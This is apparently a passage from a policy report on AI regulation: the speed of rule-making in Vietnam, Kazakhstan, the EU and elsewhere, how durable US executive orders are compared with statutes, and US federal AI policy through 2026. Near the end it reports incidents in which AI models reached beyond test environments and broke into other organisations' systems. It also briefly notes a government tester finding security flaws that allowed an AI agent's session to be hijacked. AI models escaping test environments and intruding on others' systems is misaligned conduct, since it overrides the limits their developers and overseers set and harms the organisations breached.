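Penalties come later still, as the law leaves administrative sanctions to the government. Decree 401 takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026), and sets fines for the digital technology industry of up to 200 million dong (less than $8,000) for an organisation. Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) gives examples of violations, such as withholding data from an industry database or obstructing lawful research. It is unclear whether the decree covers breaches of the AI law. If it does, the maximum fine is trivial for any large developer.

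The security ministry has pursued AI-generated fakes separately. In May 2026 it proposed tougher penalties for them in a draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data, as Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026) reports. The government issued a decree on those subjects in August, effective immediately, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026).

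No penalties under the AI law seem to have been published so far. The law requires officials to publish their sanctions, so they have probably imposed none. This is unsurprising, since the portal is three months old and most existing systems still have time to comply.

Vietnam also shows that adopting rules quickly can shorten how long they last. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a Digital Technology Industry Law with a chapter on AI, including labelling duties that applied from 1 January 2026, as VietNamNet reported. The new law repealed that chapter from 1 March, after two months in force. It kept the labelling duty in a new form, so this was more a replacement than a retreat, but companies that had prepared for the first law had to review the new requirements.

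### Kazakhstan's law

Kazakhstan moved more slowly than Vietnam. Khamidullina and Greshnikov call its law the first specialised AI statute in the Eurasian Economic Union, the Russian-led trade bloc. The law has 31 articles, compared with 35 in Vietnam's.

Besides setting risk classes and prohibitions, Kazakhstan's law requires labels on synthetic content (Unicase's *Kazakhstan’s First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026*). People should also be told when AI has influenced a decision about them and may ask for an explanation, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Adopts Central Asia’s First AI Law*. Unlike a filing duty, those rights let individuals make a claim against a company or an agency. But they do little unless an official or a judge will order an explanation when a ministry refuses to give one. The country's supervisor follows the president's directions,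 and no penalty under the law seems to have drawn public attention.

Both governments quickly adopted statutes that impose binding duties, but neither has yet shown that it will enforce its statute against a major company.

### Democracies that have not adopted a law

Canada began well before either of them. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and kills pending government bills, so C-27 died without being voted down. The government formed after the 2025 election said it would not bring the act back in its old form, and Canada ended that year with no general AI statute.

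A table of enacted laws leaves out failed bills such as Canada's, which makes democracies look faster than they are. If Canada is counted as a fifth statute and the slowest, the probability that the two autocracies would be the fastest by chance falls from one in six to one in ten. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a draft that dies inside an autocratic ministry may never become public, so it can't be counted.

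Britain's failure to adopt binding rules on frontier AI has a different cause, its government's own doubts. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers then postponed it more than once and had not published a bill by the end of 2025. The government's very large majority in the House of Commons made it close to a single decision-maker in veto-player terms, so it could have passed a frontier AI law in months if it had wanted one. An autocrat with the same doubts would probably have been no quicker.

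### The trouble with counting laws

A larger sample would help. Several organisations count AI laws across countries. Stanford University's AI Index, for example, searches many countries' legislation for laws that mention artificial intelligence. Researchers could in principle match these counts to V-Dem's regime categories to test whether autocracies legislate sooner.

A comparison of regimes by the number of AI laws their legislatures pass would be hard to interpret. The count leaves out American executive orders and measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which are supposed to be fast. It treats a law that funds AI research the same as one that bans an AI system. Rich countries with large technology industries have more reason to regulate, and many of them are democracies, so it would be hard to separate the effect of regime type from that of wealth. Governments also copy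 each other, as Vietnam did, so their laws are not independent observations.

A better dataset would record each binding duty, the date of its first draft, the legal instrument used, and the date officials could first apply it. It would also include bills that failed. Researchers could then estimate how much longer a democracy takes than an autocracy using the same instrument, while accounting for bills that are still pending. Until such data exist, the claim about speed can rest on little more than the six cases above.

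### What the EU got for its 39 months

The EU's long process gave legislators time to change the first proposal. The Commission wrote its April 2021 proposal as a product-safety law. Chun and colleagues recount that Parliament added a fundamental-rights agenda, against pressure from the Commission.

The larger change was the addition of rules for general-purpose AI. The original risk classes sorted systems by their use, which suits a tool for screening job applicants but not a model with many uses. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk. The threshold for that category is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) used in training. Chun and colleagues report that it was a compromise between Parliament and the Commission, one of which wanted 10²⁴ and the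 other 10²⁶. If the EU had matched China's four months, its act would have taken effect in August 2021 without any rules for such models.

It was partly luck that the EU was still working on its act when the technology changed, since the process was slow for ordinary reasons. China responded to the same change by issuing another set of measures, and a government that can adopt a rule every year has less need to get each one right. The EU's slower process also gave companies and national governments more time to lobby. The French president pressed for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, and the final act contains wide ones, though not for models with systemic risk. Whether these exemptions improved the act depends on how dangerous one thinks open models are.

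Consultation in the EU at least left a record of the changes and of which institutions argued for them, whereas Vietnam's biometric prohibitions disappeared between one version of the text and the next.

### Can democracies go faster?

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, argues that democracies can adopt AI rules quickly without giving up oversight. The paper starts from a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Under Enow's proposal, elected legislatures would set broad limits, and standing expert bodies would make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. Rules would define the results a system must achieve instead of the process for building it. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under temporary rules, would supply evidence for permanent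 laws.

The essay is mostly about how fast governments use AI rather than how fast they restrain it. A 30-day deployment order isn't evidence of how long a safety law takes. The essay gives examples of adaptation, such as the AI councils in Japan and South Korea, but doesn't measure how much time they saved. Delegation speeds up only the second stage, because a legislature must first pass the law that creates the expert body.

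But regulators can act quickly once a law has delegated power to them. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and the service went offline there for about a month. The authority needed no new law because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gave it the power. It acted before China had published a draft of its generative AI measures. Biden's order likewise based its reporting duty on an old statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Both cases suggest that the powers a government already has when a new risk appears matter at least as much as regime type.

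Legislatures can also be quicker than the EU's record suggests. In California, a state senator introduced SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from frontier models, in February 2024. It went through ten major revisions and passed the legislature by early September, according to Chun and colleagues, but the governor vetoed it. Its narrower successor, SB 53, went from introduction to legal effect in about a year, which is slower than Vietnam but may not be much slower than Kazakhstan.

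## How long executive orders last compared with statutes

AI executive orders and statutes are too new to show how long each normally lasts. The best measurements of durability come from the United States, where government archivists have listed every executive order since 1937 along with what later presidents did to it. Political scientists have used that list to study why presidents revoke orders, and others have studied how often Congress repeals laws or closes agencies. Hardly anyone has directly compared how long orders and laws last, according to Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* (2024).

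Much of this work uses survival analysis, a set of statistical methods from medicine for estimating how long things last and what makes them end sooner. These methods can include cases that are still going when the data stop. The main quantity they estimate is the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

### Why presidents revoke some orders and keep others

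Sharece Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Some predictors of revocation are fixed when the president signs the order. A president who faces a hostile Congress tends to write a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to dislike. An order that cites a recent statute has a firmer legal basis than one that relies on the president's general constitutional powers. Other predictors change over time. Revocation becomes more likely when a president who disagrees with the order's author takes office, and less likely in election years, when a controversial reversal does more political harm.

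According to Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of unofficial study notes, the risk of revocation was about 20 percent lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's party does not control all of Congress. The risk was 30 percent lower for orders with a recent statutory basis and 24 percent lower for foreign-policy orders. These figures are only a rough guide because they are second-hand.

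A follow-up manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, covers 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013 and leaves out ceremonial ones such as those creating medals. Presidents revoked 972 of them (33 percent) and substantively amended 330 (11 percent). In an average year, an order had a 1.1 percent chance of revocation. At a constant rate, half of all orders would still be in force after 63 years.

The manuscript also reports that the odds of revocation were 86 percent lower under divided government than when one party held both the presidency and Congress. They were 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the sitting president than when 28 percent did. Its explanation is that Congress and the public can punish a president for a large change of policy, through hearings, new laws or lost popularity.

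Presidents may also amend an order when they fear Congress would retaliate if they revoked it. When Congress was less gridlocked, and so better able to retaliate, presidents were less likely to revoke orders and more likely to amend them. An order that counts as surviving may therefore have lost some of its original duties.

### What the count of revocations misses

In 1986 President Reagan signed an order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called them "obsolete or inactive". Excluding that order lowers the share of orders since 1937 that presidents have revoked from about 25 percent to about 19 percent, and it weakens Thrower's main effects.

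Lowande and Poznansky rechecked the data and found errors, including 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors changed the results little. The choice of control variables mattered more, because each main predictor could appear to raise the risk of revocation, lower it or have no clear effect, depending on which controls they included. The most consistent result was that disagreement between the two presidents raises the risk. They suspect the results are unstable partly because the method treats revocations as separate events, although one signature can revoke hundreds of orders. I would therefore put little weight on the finding about divided government at the time of signing and more on the finding about disagreement.

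An order can also have no practical effect even though no president has revoked it. In January 2009, President Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year. The order stayed in force for the rest of his presidency, but the prison never closed. The number of orders formally in force has grown almost continuously since the mid-twentieth century, presumably because presidents seldom revoke old ones. Roughly 75 percent of orders have never been revoked, so at most that share still has any effect.

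The 1.1 percent yearly rate may be too low for a prominent order today. Thrower's data end in 2013 and Lowande and Poznansky's in January 2021, so neither covers January 2025, when President Trump revoked 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda at once, including the AI order. He had revoked 11 of Obama's orders on taking office in 2017. Reagan's mass revocation removed obsolete orders, but Trump's in 2025 cancelled policies that were still in use. Presidents are also signing more orders. Christi Thrower (2026), in *Trump uses executive orders to expand power*, counts 218 in the first year of Trump's second term, nearly three times the yearly average since 1937.

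### Outcomes that cannot be undone

Lowande and Poznansky offer a different explanation of why orders last. They distinguish a policy, an instruction about what the government should do, from its outcomes. A successor can cancel the instruction with a signature, but has less to gain from doing so if the outcomes can't be reversed.

They call an outcome immutable if reversing it is impractical or much more expensive than leaving it alone. In their data, an order counts as having immutable outcomes if it does at least one of these things:

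- It releases assets or people that the government cannot get back, as when it sells land or publishes secrets.
- It moves or alters physical property.
- It assigns property or staff to a specific purpose, as when it sets land aside for bombing practice.

The ban on American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions has none of these features. Reagan introduced it, and since then Democratic presidents have lifted it and Republican ones have restored it. They can do this because the rule has effect only while the government applies it.

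About 41 percent of the orders fell into the immutable group. By January 2021, presidents had revoked 21 percent of the non-ceremonial orders in that group and 30 percent of the others. Older orders have had more time to be revoked, so Lowande and Poznansky also checked whether presidents revoked each order during the next presidential term. The average chance of this was 11 percent. It was about 6.6 percentage points lower for immutable orders and about 4.5 points higher when the next president came from the other party.

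Averages don't show the combined effect of these conditions. The coefficients for the simplest model imply the following rates of revocation in the next term when government was unified (one party controlled both the presidency and Congress) in both the signing term and the next.

| Next president | Orders with reversible outcomes | Orders with immutable outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same party | 8% | 3% |
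| Other party | 28% | 14% |

A change of party more than triples the risk to a reversible order, but 72 percent of reversible orders still survive the next term after such a change. The earlier eight-year average assumed that every president from the other party revokes everything. If each party won half the time and the rates in the table held for every later term, a reversible order would last about 22 years on average. That figure suits a typical order, which few voters have heard of. *Between Two Fires* reports that salient and complex orders are more likely to change, and a president's main order on AI is probably both.

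The clearest of Lowande and Poznansky's cases concerns surplus military equipment. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers that the government had passed to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but very little changed. The Defense Department had already scrapped much of the equipment, and some of the vehicles in Michigan had become targets at a National Guard range. Police departments would also have had to pay for shipping a second time, knowing that another president might recall the equipment again.

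The nine-point gap should be interpreted with caution. Lowande and Poznansky classified 63 percent of the orders by matching phrases in their titles and did not check whether each order was carried out. Two people who independently classified a sample of 200 agreed on 88.5 percent. An order that transfers a plot of land takes full effect at once, so a president has no reason to revoke it, and its survival on paper does not show that it resisted change. The theory itself predicts this, so the statistics cannot show how many outcomes have lasted. The cases are better evidence on that point, but Lowande and Poznansky chose them because the mechanism was likely to operate there.

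The evidence also applies less well to modern orders. Until the early 1950s, most executive orders had direct effects on government property or staff, but since Reagan only about one in five has had such effects. Fewer than 10 percent of 104 orders on technology counted as immutable.

### Statutes, programmes and agencies

A president can revoke an executive order with one signature, but Congress rarely repeals a major law outright. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about two every three years. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals cluster when the majority party is ideologically united and has returned to power after a long time in the minority. Members of Congress who opposed the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, forced more than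 fifty votes on repealing it between 2013 and 2016, and it is still in force.

But Congress can change a law substantially and keep its name, so Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how soon Congress amends significant laws. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, the reverse of Thrower's result for orders. A unified majority may be able to write a law that later majorities struggle to change, whereas a president cannot protect an order that way and may have to make it moderate if it is to last. However, Thrower's result changes easily with the control variables, so the two findings may not conflict.

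Federal programmes are less secure than their reputation suggests. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that terminations and restructurings are common and that programmes' budgets change significantly. A Congress is most likely to end, remake or cut a programme when its party make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. A change of party therefore threatens statutory programmes too, even if it affects them more slowly than executive orders.

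The closest thing to a direct test of whether the legal instrument affects durability is a study of agencies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, some by statute and some by executive action. Other things being equal, those created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated. For illustration, if 4 percent of agencies created by executive action and 2 percent of statutory agencies closed each year, 66 percent of the executive agencies and 82 percent of the statutory ones would survive after ten years.

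Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk rose by 236 percent when control of both the presidency and Congress had switched from one party to the other. It also rose in wartime, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

Some of the advantage of statutes may come from which agencies Congress chooses to create, since an agency that can get through Congress probably starts with more support than one a president sets up alone. Lewis controlled for an agency's size and whether it was meant to be temporary, but not for its initial support. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found no difference between the two kinds of agency, though its sample favoured agencies that survived. Even so, I think Lewis's result is the best single estimate of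 how much a statute adds to an agency's durability.

The table shows why the other figures do not combine into a verdict.

| What the study followed | Period | What counted as an end | How often it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive orders (Lowande and Poznansky) | 1937–2021 | Formal revocation | About 25% |
| Non-ceremonial orders (*Between Two Fires*) | 1955–2013 | Revocation or complete replacement | 33% |
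| Federal agencies (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a new name, location and function together | 59% |
| Major statutes (Ragusa and Birkhead) | 1877–2012 | Repeal | 89 repeals |

On these figures, executive orders look far more durable than agencies, many of which Congress created by law. About 3.8 percent of agencies ended each year, compared with 1.1 percent of orders. This is probably because an agency needs money every year, which gives its opponents regular chances to attack it, while a forgotten order needs no funding. The studies of orders also include thousands of minor ones, whereas the studies of statutes concentrate on important laws. The studies count different events as well. An amendment can strengthen a law, so a high rate of amendment does not necessarily show weakness, and when Congress abolishes an agency, it usually gives the agency's functions to another.

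Presidents also tend to use orders when Congress will not act, so orders on contested subjects start with more opponents than statutes do. A fair test would track similar policies, some set by statute and some by order, and record when each stopped having its intended effect. Nobody seems to have done this for safety regulation.

### Features that should help or hurt an AI order

The best-supported predictor of whether an executive order will be revoked is a new president who disagrees with it. An AI order associated with one party's president is at risk whenever the other party wins the presidency, and more so if the new president is popular and their party controls Congress. An order that either party could have written is much safer.

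How long an order lasts also depends on the kind of duty it creates. A requirement to report on training runs or share test results exists only while officials keep asking, so a successor can easily end it. Lowande and Poznansky also class most task forces, advisory committees and delegations of authority as easy to undo, and AI safety orders rely heavily on these. But an order that leases federal land for a data centre leaves behind a building and a contract. If the theory is right, presidents can more easily make lasting policy for building AI than for overseeing it.

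Some effects of a safety order can be hard to reverse even after the order is revoked. Published test results stay public, and companies may keep using testing systems they have already paid for. If an agency has turned the order's instructions into a final regulation, revoking the order does not remove the regulation.

An order's legal basis may help it last a little longer. *Between Two Fires* classifies an order as having recent statutory authority if it cites a law that Congress passed within the previous year. An order requiring AI reporting under the Defense Production Act of 1950 would not qualify.

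Longer deliberation among agencies may also make an order more durable. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower reports early evidence of this from Andrew Rudalevige, a scholar of the presidency. If this holds, an order that a few White House staff write in a week would be less durable, since fewer officials would understand it and want to keep it.

An order may also help create the outside defenders that a safety rule needs. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to argue that a sympathetic president can start a feedback loop for a weak group by adopting a policy that softens opposition to it over time. An AI order might do this for safety testers and insurers.

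These protections take time to build. President Biden signed his AI order less than 15 months before he left office, so agencies had little time to produce anything that his successor could not cancel.

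## How US federal AI policy changed between 2023 and 2026

Between October 2023 and December 2026, the US government imposed a binding duty on AI developers, removed it, tried to stop states from imposing their own, and then asked the largest companies to accept outside checks voluntarily. Congress passed no law on frontier models in those years, so almost every change needed only one person's decision, and most happened under the same president.

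### The reporting duty of October 2023

In 2023 the Biden White House first got leading developers to voluntarily commit to testing their systems for safety and security before release. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but one section imposed an obligation directly on companies.

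Biden's executive order required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic steps. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, and no publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the order. Models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA had a lower threshold of 10²³. The reports covered training plans, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously.

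Companies had to report under the Defense Production Act, but nobody had the power to stop them from releasing a model, even if its tests turned up something alarming. The act lets the president collect information from industry for national defence, and wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel reports.

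The reporting duty depended on Biden's executive order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department tried to give it a stronger legal basis by proposing a regulation that would require quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The proposal was not binding, though a final rule would probably have outlasted the order.

### What the revocation left standing

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. From then on, developers had no federal duty to report their training runs or test results. Three days later he signed a replacement that imposed no duties on developers. It directed officials to review agencies' actions under the old order, suspend or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days.

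Some measures produced under the old order survived that review. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI, but kept a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, left its 2024 guidance on generative AI available to companies, but neither this guidance nor the rules for agencies ever bound AI developers.

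### From safety institute to standards centre

The most important body to survive the revocation of Biden's order was the AI Safety Institute, a small testing body that the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST shortly after the order. The order did not create the institute by name, so the revocation did not abolish it. No statute protected it, so a commerce secretary could have closed it.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had tested one new model from each company and published the results. Either company could have withdrawn from its agreement without penalty.

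Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He gave it new tasks, such as assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But it kept the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and could still make voluntary agreements with developers.

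The testing continued under the new name. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic described similar work with CAISI that month. Both companies had an interest in looking cooperative, but the details suggest that the agreements still gave CAISI real access.

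CAISI also had defenders outside the government. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations had asked Congress to put the institute on a statutory basis. Developers benefit when expert testers find a flaw before criminals do, but they gain very little from filing quarterly reports. The reporting duty doesn't seem to have had comparable support.

### The order against state AI laws

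The administration next turned to state AI laws, which Congress had already considered restricting. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar clause to the annual defence bill failed later in the year.

Trump then acted alone. His order of 11 December 2025, which appears in the official list of AI orders in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, created the task force that challenges state laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered burdensome and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to look for federal rules that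 might override state ones.

The order bound only federal officials. State laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, and the next president can cancel the order without approval from either. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models later that month. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for such models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

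A president can act quickly on something the Senate has rejected almost unanimously, but in this case he could only sue the states and withhold funding. Companies still have to comply with the state laws in the meantime.

### A cancelled signing and a weaker order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies. The White House began planning an order on AI and cybersecurity.

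Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to attend. He cancelled because he disliked parts of the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

Twelve days later he signed an order without a ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the draft, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also adds the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted.

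A law firm's summary, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, sets out how the review should work:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.
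3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The model then goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, before any broad release.

The word "may" in the third step keeps the scheme voluntary, and the text expressly rules out using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The binding parts apply to federal agencies, which were given 30 or 60 days to strengthen their cyber defences, hire specialists and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Levi and colleagues point out that a company that does not take part may still be at a disadvantage, for instance when the government awards contracts or picks trusted partners.

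The order is also narrower than Biden's. Its test measures cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 reports covered red-team results on a wider range of dangers, including biological weapons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". "Redo" slightly overstates what the order does, because the administration restored the testing without making it mandatory.

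Officials finished the detailed framework after about 60 days. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Because the test is classified and the framework was negotiated in private, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company is taking part fully or whether officials later relax the terms.

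### A binding directive to one company

The administration still used compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (*Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, AsiaOne, 2026), presumably because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the directive disproportionate, and presents the directive as a reversal of policy.

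This was an export control, which rests on a 2018 statute that gives the executive wide discretion. Officials could impose it without a new order, public comments or a vote. They could lift it just as quickly, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public.

Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration at the time over a Pentagon contract. On 2 June Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the NSA director's discretion over which models qualify for review could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, and he named Anthropic. The directive used a different power, and the security concern may well have been genuine. Still, the company had to withdraw its best products because of a decision whose reasons outsiders could not examine. A published rule that applied to every developer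 would have made favouritism easier to detect.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. A separate executive order issued the same day mainly directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

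The accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) details in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord gave no dates, but officials and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
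| --- | --- |
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
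| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They write their own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

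A company that breaks the accord faces no direct legal consequence, because the accord creates no regulatory requirement, sets no fine and has no regulator to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves. An auditor who finds a serious failure reports it to a committee of the company's board. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a false public claim of compliance as deception, but it would then be penalizing the company for the claim, not for the unsafe model.

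The government's overseer is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in early October. It is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and its other members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force got the companies to accept dates, which the accord alone had not done. Its main leverage is informal. Six companies learned from the June directive how quickly the government can take a product off the market, and most of them also want federal contracts. But that leverage depends on what the president wants at the time, so whether a company is punished might depend on its standing with him rather than on whether it kept its promises.

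### Why the administration changed course

President Trump removed Biden's AI safeguards in January 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 he was asking for audits and pre-release reviews. This shift happened without a change of president, so it must have had another cause.

The best-documented cause is a new capability. Mythos gave the officials responsible for banks and military networks a specific reason to want early access to models. The close timing fits this explanation, with the announcement in April, the draft order in May and the signed order in June. The order's narrow focus on cyberattacks fits it too.

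By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed accidents in which their models reached beyond test environments and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' systems. The accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" is a direct response to these accidents.

Public opinion probably also mattered. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away when Trump signed the accord, and data centres had become unpopular in many communities. But the evidence for an electoral motive is mostly timing, and the accidents alone might have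 led him to sign.

Other pressures kept the response weak. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology and described AI as a race with China with no second place. Robles reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The industry was also close to the president. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

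The reversal was therefore only partial. The administration came to agree with its predecessor that the government should examine powerful models before their public release, but apart from the directive to Anthropic, it never again compelled a developer to take any safety measure. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalising self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

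Between 21 May and 12 June 2026, Trump refused to sign a voluntary review scheme because it might slow American companies down, then signed a shorter version, and his government later cut off foreigners' access to one company's best models. A developer planning its safety spending in April could not reasonably have predicted any of this. The episode counts against the idea that executive-backed rules last as long as the leader does.

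### Bills to make the arrangements permanent

Members of Congress have tried several times to write testing into law. In 2024 committees in both houses approved bills that would have established the AI Safety Institute, or a centre like it, in law. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill. It would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

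Other proposals combine federal rules with limits on state ones. The December 2025 order asked for a legislative proposal that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House (2026) published a national framework the following March. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists child protection, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce as topics, but not severe risks from frontier models.

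In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint the same week. The blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This suits a large developer, which would face one set of rules it has already prepared for.

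*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a tougher plan that circulated in November, would have government laboratories and security agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have required safeguards, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The plan keeps the accord's outside auditors and safety controls, but companies would no longer define them.

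None of these proposals seems to have become law. The accord states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump asked Congress for a law the day he signed the accord, but its purpose was to adopt the term "super intelligence".

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, when they will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and pass bills. Trump can veto those bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The newsletter Transformer wrote after the elections that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

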